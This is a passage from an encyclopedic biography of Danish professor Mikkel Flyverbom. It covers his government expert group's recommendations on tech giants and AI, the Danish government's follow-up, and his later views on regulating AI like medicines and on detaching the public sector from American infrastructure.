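On 29 February 2024 the group presented 13 recommendations on how tech giants develop and use AI. Flyverbom signed the preface. The recommendations cover reliable information, children, copyright and market dominance, but not artificial general intelligence. That April the government set out its plans for each recommendation in Erhvervsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 118 alm. del* (2024), in response to a question from Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party.

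To keep information reliable, the group wanted tech giants to label AI-generated content on their platforms, so that someone who sees a video of a politician can tell whether AI generated it. The government said it would argue for this with the next European Commission and during the Danish presidency.

The group also recommended giving researchers and authorities effective access to AI models. Outsiders who can only question a chatbot see individual answers. Access to the model and the data behind it would let them test it systematically for bias or find out what it had learned from. The government proposed to provide this access through Article 40 of the DSA, which covers access to platforms' data, by interpreting it broadly enough to include language models' training data. This would help only with models used by the online platforms and search engines that the DSA covers, so a company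 that sold a model directly to hospitals or banks could fall outside it.

The group wanted chatbots to be switched off by default in services that children are likely to use. It also wanted users to be able to remove them without paying, and the chatbots to be free of manipulative design. The government again promised to argue for this in the EU. It went further on toys, for which an EU regulation was being negotiated. It would ask for toys with built-in AI to be classed as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and to require certification by an independent body before children could use them.

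The copyright recommendations would shift the burden of proof. Ordinarily, a novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books has to prove it without seeing the training data. The group wanted a presumption that a model contains copyrighted work, so the tech giant would have to document that it had not broken the law. It also asked for EU rules on licensing, a European supervisor, and a way for rights holders to complain at European level. The developer chose the training data and is far better placed than the novelist to find out what it contains, even if it cannot trace every text in a collection of billions.

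The government committed only to raising the three proposals in "relevant" EU copyright forums, and it suggested that the Commission's new AI Office could handle supervision. In September 2025, a separate expert group under the Ministry of Culture recommended more transparency about training data and better conditions for collective licensing, according to Bech-Bruun's *New report from the Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The two groups' proposals overlap, perhaps because the first group influenced the second or because both had listened to the same authors and musicians.

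As part of its follow-up on market dominance, the Danish government said it would write guidelines for buying and using AI in the public sector, and would examine whether it could offer Danish-language material as training data to Danish and European companies. It also wanted the Commission to investigate whether the DMA should cover the tech giants' cloud services, the rented computers that other organisations use to store data and run programs.

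By late 2026, only one main proposal from either report, the change in the age of data consent, had clearly led to a new Danish rule. The outcome of the European proposals is unconfirmed. Even where EU law has moved in the direction the group wanted, the change is hard to attribute to the group, because many bodies advised Denmark and Denmark was one of 27 member states arguing for their preferences.

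### The third report: digital infrastructure

The group's third and final report, launched on 12 December 2024, sets out seven principles on digital infrastructure, meaning the systems, including cloud services, that other services and much of daily life depend on. The group was concerned about this dependence. *Politiken* headlined an interview with the point that no Dane should have to join Facebook to find out whether they have been picked for the weekend's team. A parent who needs Facebook for this can reject every cookie and still have no real choice about using the platform, so the consent rules in the first report would do little to help.

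Three ministers attended the launch. The digital minister, Caroline Stage, said Denmark had taken the first step by acknowledging its dependence, but would not escape it overnight and had to help build alternatives. Bødskov thanked the group for showing how the country could avoid becoming "slaves to the tech giants". According to CBS, Flyverbom and the three ministers also published an article in the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* calling for an end to the tech giants' "empires".

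It is unusual for the chair of an external group to write an article with ministers, because the group's value to the public depends partly on its willingness to tell them things they would rather not hear. The article brought the principles more attention than a professor could have won alone, but it also made it harder for Flyverbom to complain later if the ministers did nothing. Its subject suited the government, since the companies criticised in it were foreign and most of the remedies lay with the EU. A recommendation that Danish ministries cancel their own contracts with those companies would have put more strain on his relationship with the ministers.

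One of the group's own members was also dissatisfied with the report. In DataEthics.eu's *Her er de konkrete råd til regeringen ang. tech-giganterne* ("Here is the concrete advice to the government on the tech giants"), she set out specific proposals that she had tried to get into it. Her complaint has some force, because anyone can check whether a company has switched off autoplay, but it is much harder to show that a government has failed to follow a principle. Stage replied, in effect, that a country has to agree on a direction before it can act. That may be true, though the group's first two reports had proposed both a direction and specific measures.

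The group's original two-year term had ended by the launch. Digitalt Kompas' *Bilag til Anbefalinger fra den nationale høring den 29. september 2025* (2025), part of the papers for a national hearing in September 2025, still introduced Flyverbom as the group's chair. He was probably its former chair by then, since the group had already delivered its final report.

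## Public statements on artificial intelligence and technology companies

Flyverbom states his own views on AI, as distinct from the expert group's, most clearly in his preface to the group's February 2024 report on AI. He objects to companies presenting AI as a force of nature and argues that commercial competition drives its development. If he is right, AI has its current form because particular firms chose to build certain products and hurried to release them before their rivals.

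He also thinks it makes no sense to divide people into the brave and the fearful. Doing so shifts the discussion from the products to people's character. A doctor may be eager to use software that reads X-rays and still not want a chatbot in her ten-year-old's messaging app.

From Denmark, though, competition between technology companies can seem impossible to control, because a company that slows down alone loses ground and the Danish market is too small to make them all slow down. Flyverbom had answered this in *Expert group ready to tighten social media regulations*, a Copenhagen Business School interview about the group's first report. He said that Europe can set conditions for access to its consumers and that the companies are technically able to meet them. He expected them to "fight this to the hilt" with "armies of lawyers", but he was optimistic.

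Flyverbom has long compared digital technology with industry. In CBS WIRE's *The digital transformation is in motion*, a 2021 interview, he pointed out that democratic institutions, not the factories, ended child labour and the dumping of wastewater. "We cannot expect companies to do that themselves," he said. In 2023 he added that industrialisation had largely been for the better and that those harms had never been a necessary part of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI must be either accepted with its harms or rejected entirely. But enforcement is harder for Denmark in this case, because its inspectors could enter Danish factories, whereas most of the companies Flyverbom has in mind design their products in the United States.

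### Medicines and chemicals as a model

In the preface, Flyverbom offers the rules for medicines and chemicals as a model for regulating AI. A drug company normally has to test a new medicine on patients and have a regulator accept the results before selling it, and must keep reporting side effects afterwards. EU chemicals law requires manufacturers and importers to register safety data before selling a substance in large amounts.

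The comparison is strongest on the burden of proof. It is reasonable to make the company produce the evidence because it knows most about the product and earns money from it. The comparison also weakens the objection that strict rules destroy an industry, since Novo Nordisk became one of Denmark's largest companies under such rules. However, drug companies can fund their trials through patents and high prices, and a small software firm may have neither.

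Flyverbom had already asked for something similar for social media in the 2023 interview, when he said that companies should at least be able to document that their algorithms do not harm users' physical or mental health. Taken literally, this is stricter than the law on medicines. Regulators approve chemotherapy, which makes patients very ill, because the benefits outweigh the harm. No platform could show that its algorithm leaves nobody worse off. A rule closer to the one for medicines would have the company measure both benefits and harms and let an authority weigh them, but the authority would then have to decide what a video feed is good for, which is less obvious than what a cancer drug is good for.

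Measuring the harms is feasible. A platform can give half of a group of volunteers a chronological feed, leave the other half with the usual one, and ask both halves about their sleep and mood after three months. The platform already has the users and the software, so the trial should cost it far less than a pharmaceutical company spends on a drug trial.

The comparison is harder to apply to general AI models. Søren Hauberg, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, describes the difficulty in Computerworld's *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026), which the magazine labels as advertising. Developers feed a model huge amounts of data and examples and hope that it learns the patterns it needs to handle new tasks. Hauberg calls this a rather "hope-based" approach, because nobody knows whether the model has learned the intended patterns. He wants much more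 systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks.

Doctors also use some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because the patients in a good trial resemble those who will later take the drug, so the results apply to them too. A chatbot's developer can't assume that test results will apply to later use in the same way. People will use the chatbot for homework, legal letters and company when they are lonely, and some will try to make it misbehave. The developer may also change the model a month after testing it, while a tablet stays the same.

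Chemicals are the better comparison here. A solvent can end up in paint, glue or a cleaning product, so regulators have had to deal with many uses and users. They have also had to protect people who never chose to use it, such as those who live downstream from a factory. Flyverbom's own examples from 2021 also involve people who did not choose the technology. He described Danish municipalities exploring whether algorithms could predict which children would get into trouble later in life, or which long-term unemployed people might move further from work. He warned that such tools could interfere in sensitive decisions and undermine citizens' rights. Unlike a patient offered a pill, a family may have no chance to refuse, because it may not know that the municipality has scored it.

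Approval mostly controls sales, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Medicines law also applies earlier, because a company needs permission before it first tries a drug on people. An AI law based on medicines law would need a similar checkpoint during development, and someone would have to decide when that checkpoint should come.

### The hearing of September 2025

By the end of 2024 Flyverbom was talking more about who owns digital infrastructure. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Third report from government expert group, headed by MSC Professor Mikkel Flyverbom* (2025), he found it problematic that tech giants control parts of it, because they focus on technology and profit and do not necessarily prioritize citizens' protection or democratic values. He also signed a newspaper article with three ministers under the blunter headline "We must take power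 back from the tech giants" (Stage, Bødskov and colleagues, *Vi skal tage magten tilbage fra techgiganterne*, 2024).

He expressed the same view at a national hearing on social media and search engines on 29 September 2025. According to the organisers' summary of the speakers' proposals, Digitalt Kompas' *Eksperternes specifikke forslag fra høring om sociale medier og søgemaskiner*, Flyverbom's basic view is that the technological infrastructure is out of step with the values on which Danes build their society, and that AI is accelerating this. Some of the wording may be the organisers' own.

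His first proposal was to begin a "digital power study" as soon as possible to map who owns and controls each part of Denmark's digital infrastructure. It is the most modest of the five proposals and probably the most useful to start with, because a government needs to know what it depends on before it can sensibly decide what to replace. He also wanted researchers, media producers and others who produce data to have access to data that could support a future society and build the skills it needs. The expert group had asked for data mainly so that researchers could examine the platforms, but here Flyverbom also wanted it for building things.

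Flyverbom then called for much more protection and more rules, "not fewer". Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, told the same hearing that the existing European laws are good and that enforcing them is what matters. Flyverbom had sounded closer to her in 2023, when he said that the group's recommendations rested on EU legislation already adopted or on its way, and that the problem was enforcement. The two positions are compatible, but regulators have a limited number of lawyers, and each new rule adds to their work.

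Another speaker, Karen Rønde, took the idea of a medicines-style regime further than Flyverbom did. She heads an organisation that seeks payment from platforms for Danish media content, and she proposed that Denmark lead EU work on licences for dominant global tech companies. She cited medicines, banking, food and broadcasting as fields that already have licensing systems. Her scheme would license the company, whereas medicines regulation also requires approval of the individual product. It would also give her organisation's members a strong position in negotiations, because respecting copyright would be a condition of the licence.

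Flyverbom's fourth proposal was an industrial policy. Society would invest in new communication structures without the big American companies, much as it invests in roads and the electricity grid. It would also make room for other firms that give people access to information, debate and communities. Products would have to meet particular specifications and values, which he thought would also help European companies compete.

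This is hard to reconcile with the call for more rules. *Digital Revival* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act impose burdensome obligations that may hinder economic dynamism and sometimes discourage companies from trying new technologies. The DMA applies only to dominant platforms, as Flyverbom could answer, but the GDPR applies to nearly everyone, and the cost of complying is a heavier burden for a start-up in Aarhus than for Google. Even Peter Christian Bech-Nielsen, a technology journalist at *Ingeniøren* who, like Flyverbom, wants to end the tech giants' dominance, told the hearing that compliance should become easier for small and medium-sized European firms.

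### Detaching the public sector

Flyverbom's fifth and most far-reaching proposal was for the public sector to detach itself from American and Chinese infrastructure, so that Denmark does not have "parasites" inside its systems. The word is unfair to suppliers whose email and spreadsheets work reliably, but it conveys his worry that suppliers gain power over their customers.

The objection about cost is most credible when it comes from people who want to move away from American technology anyway. Bech-Nielsen told the hearing that favouring European companies in public tenders is "going to hurt" and would lead to higher tariffs. In *Should DTU rely on US software?*, Hauberg (2026) concedes that moving away from American software would take "both time and money". Both think the change is worth it. Bech-Nielsen argues that Denmark would otherwise become a "digital vassal state" at a time when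 the American president is hostile to it and has the support of the tech executives.

EPICENTER's claims support the objection that Europe may lack the capability to replace American technology. It describes the EU as unable to fund innovation and cites an estimate that the total value of the EU's listed companies falls €10.4 trillion short in a comparison with the OECD. That total is a crude measure of whether a Danish hospital could find a European supplier for its patient records. Still, if Europe has struggled to fund large technology firms, a ministry that cancels an American contract may find that the replacement is worse or doesn't exist yet. EPICENTER would begin with finance and lighter regulation, whereas Flyverbom would begin with public investment and stricter requirements.

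The summary of his proposals gives no budget, timetable or order for replacing systems. The order matters because losing the system that pays out pensions would do far more damage than losing a video-meeting service. A Danish authority could download an American or Chinese AI model and run it on its own servers, where the developer could not switch it off. The proposal also does not make clear whether Flyverbom would count that as detachment, and the answer affects the cost.

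### Later interviews and a project with publishers

Flyverbom had raised the theme of detachment before the hearing. In March 2025, the headline of Stensbæk and Brink's *Professor* (2025), a morning interview on the Danish radio channel P1, was that it makes good sense to replace American software. The following January, Hjortlund's *Professor* (2026), written for the news agency Ritzau, had a headline about three reasons to leave the tech giants. Editors often write headlines, so these indicate the general direction of his views but not his reasons.

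By March 2026, Flyverbom had discussed digital infrastructure on a podcast with Rindom (2026), in *On the politics of the digital domain*. The topics in the host's description include why technology is never neutral, how AI and platforms widen access while creating new gatekeepers, why society should govern digital infrastructure as it does roads and electricity, and the balance between individual responsibility and political action.

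Flyverbom also took part in Platform Intelligence in News (PIN), a Danish project on AI tools that publishers control themselves, as an alternative to relying on the big platforms. This aim fits his 2021 comments that the platforms had undermined the business models of many content producers and that newspapers had come to depend on them without thinking about the long-term consequences. A newspaper with its own recommendation system can give a story about the local council more weight than one about a celebrity, which it cannot do in Facebook's feed.

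Copenhagen Business School lists Flyverbom as a "Partner" in PIN, which suggests that someone else led the project, and dates it from 1 October 2020 to 1 October 2023. The later date sometimes given for PIN comes from the school's news article of 12 May 2025, *Danske medier tager styringen over AI med PIN-projektet* ("Danish media take control of AI with the PIN project"). The school was probably publicising a finished project, although PIN may have been extended. The headline does not show that publishers adopted the tools or gained readers or income from them. PIN's results and Flyverbom's contribution to them remain unconfirmed.

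### Artificial general intelligence and AI safety

The 2024 AI report states that the expert group did not address the companies' aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. The group chose to limit its scope this way, which doesn't show whether its chair thought AGI was likely, distant or dangerous.

As of December 2026, Flyverbom is not known to have made any later statement on AGI, humans losing control of AI or catastrophic risk. Copenhagen Business School's *Digitalisation and AI* names him as one of four professors on a panel about Europe's place in the AI race, which covered scenarios for superintelligent AI, and as one of six on an ethics panel that covered the risks of superintelligent systems. The school does not attribute any particular view to him.

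His other statements do not settle the matter. His objection to the "force of nature" story does not show that he is sceptical about AGI, because people who fear a catastrophe also insist that companies are choosing to build these systems and could choose otherwise. The title of the 2026 podcast episode refers to "aligning AI with society and business". In AI safety research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In Rindom's description, the word refers to how well technology fits organisations and society, so the title does not indicate that Flyverbom has taken up the technical problem.

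Flyverbom has asked for safety in a more familiar sense. He has asked that companies document how their products affect health, that outsiders be able to examine algorithms, and that public authorities understand a tool before they let it influence decisions about citizens. Someone worried about losing control of AI could support all of these measures and still think they fall far short. Whether Flyverbom would agree is unknown.
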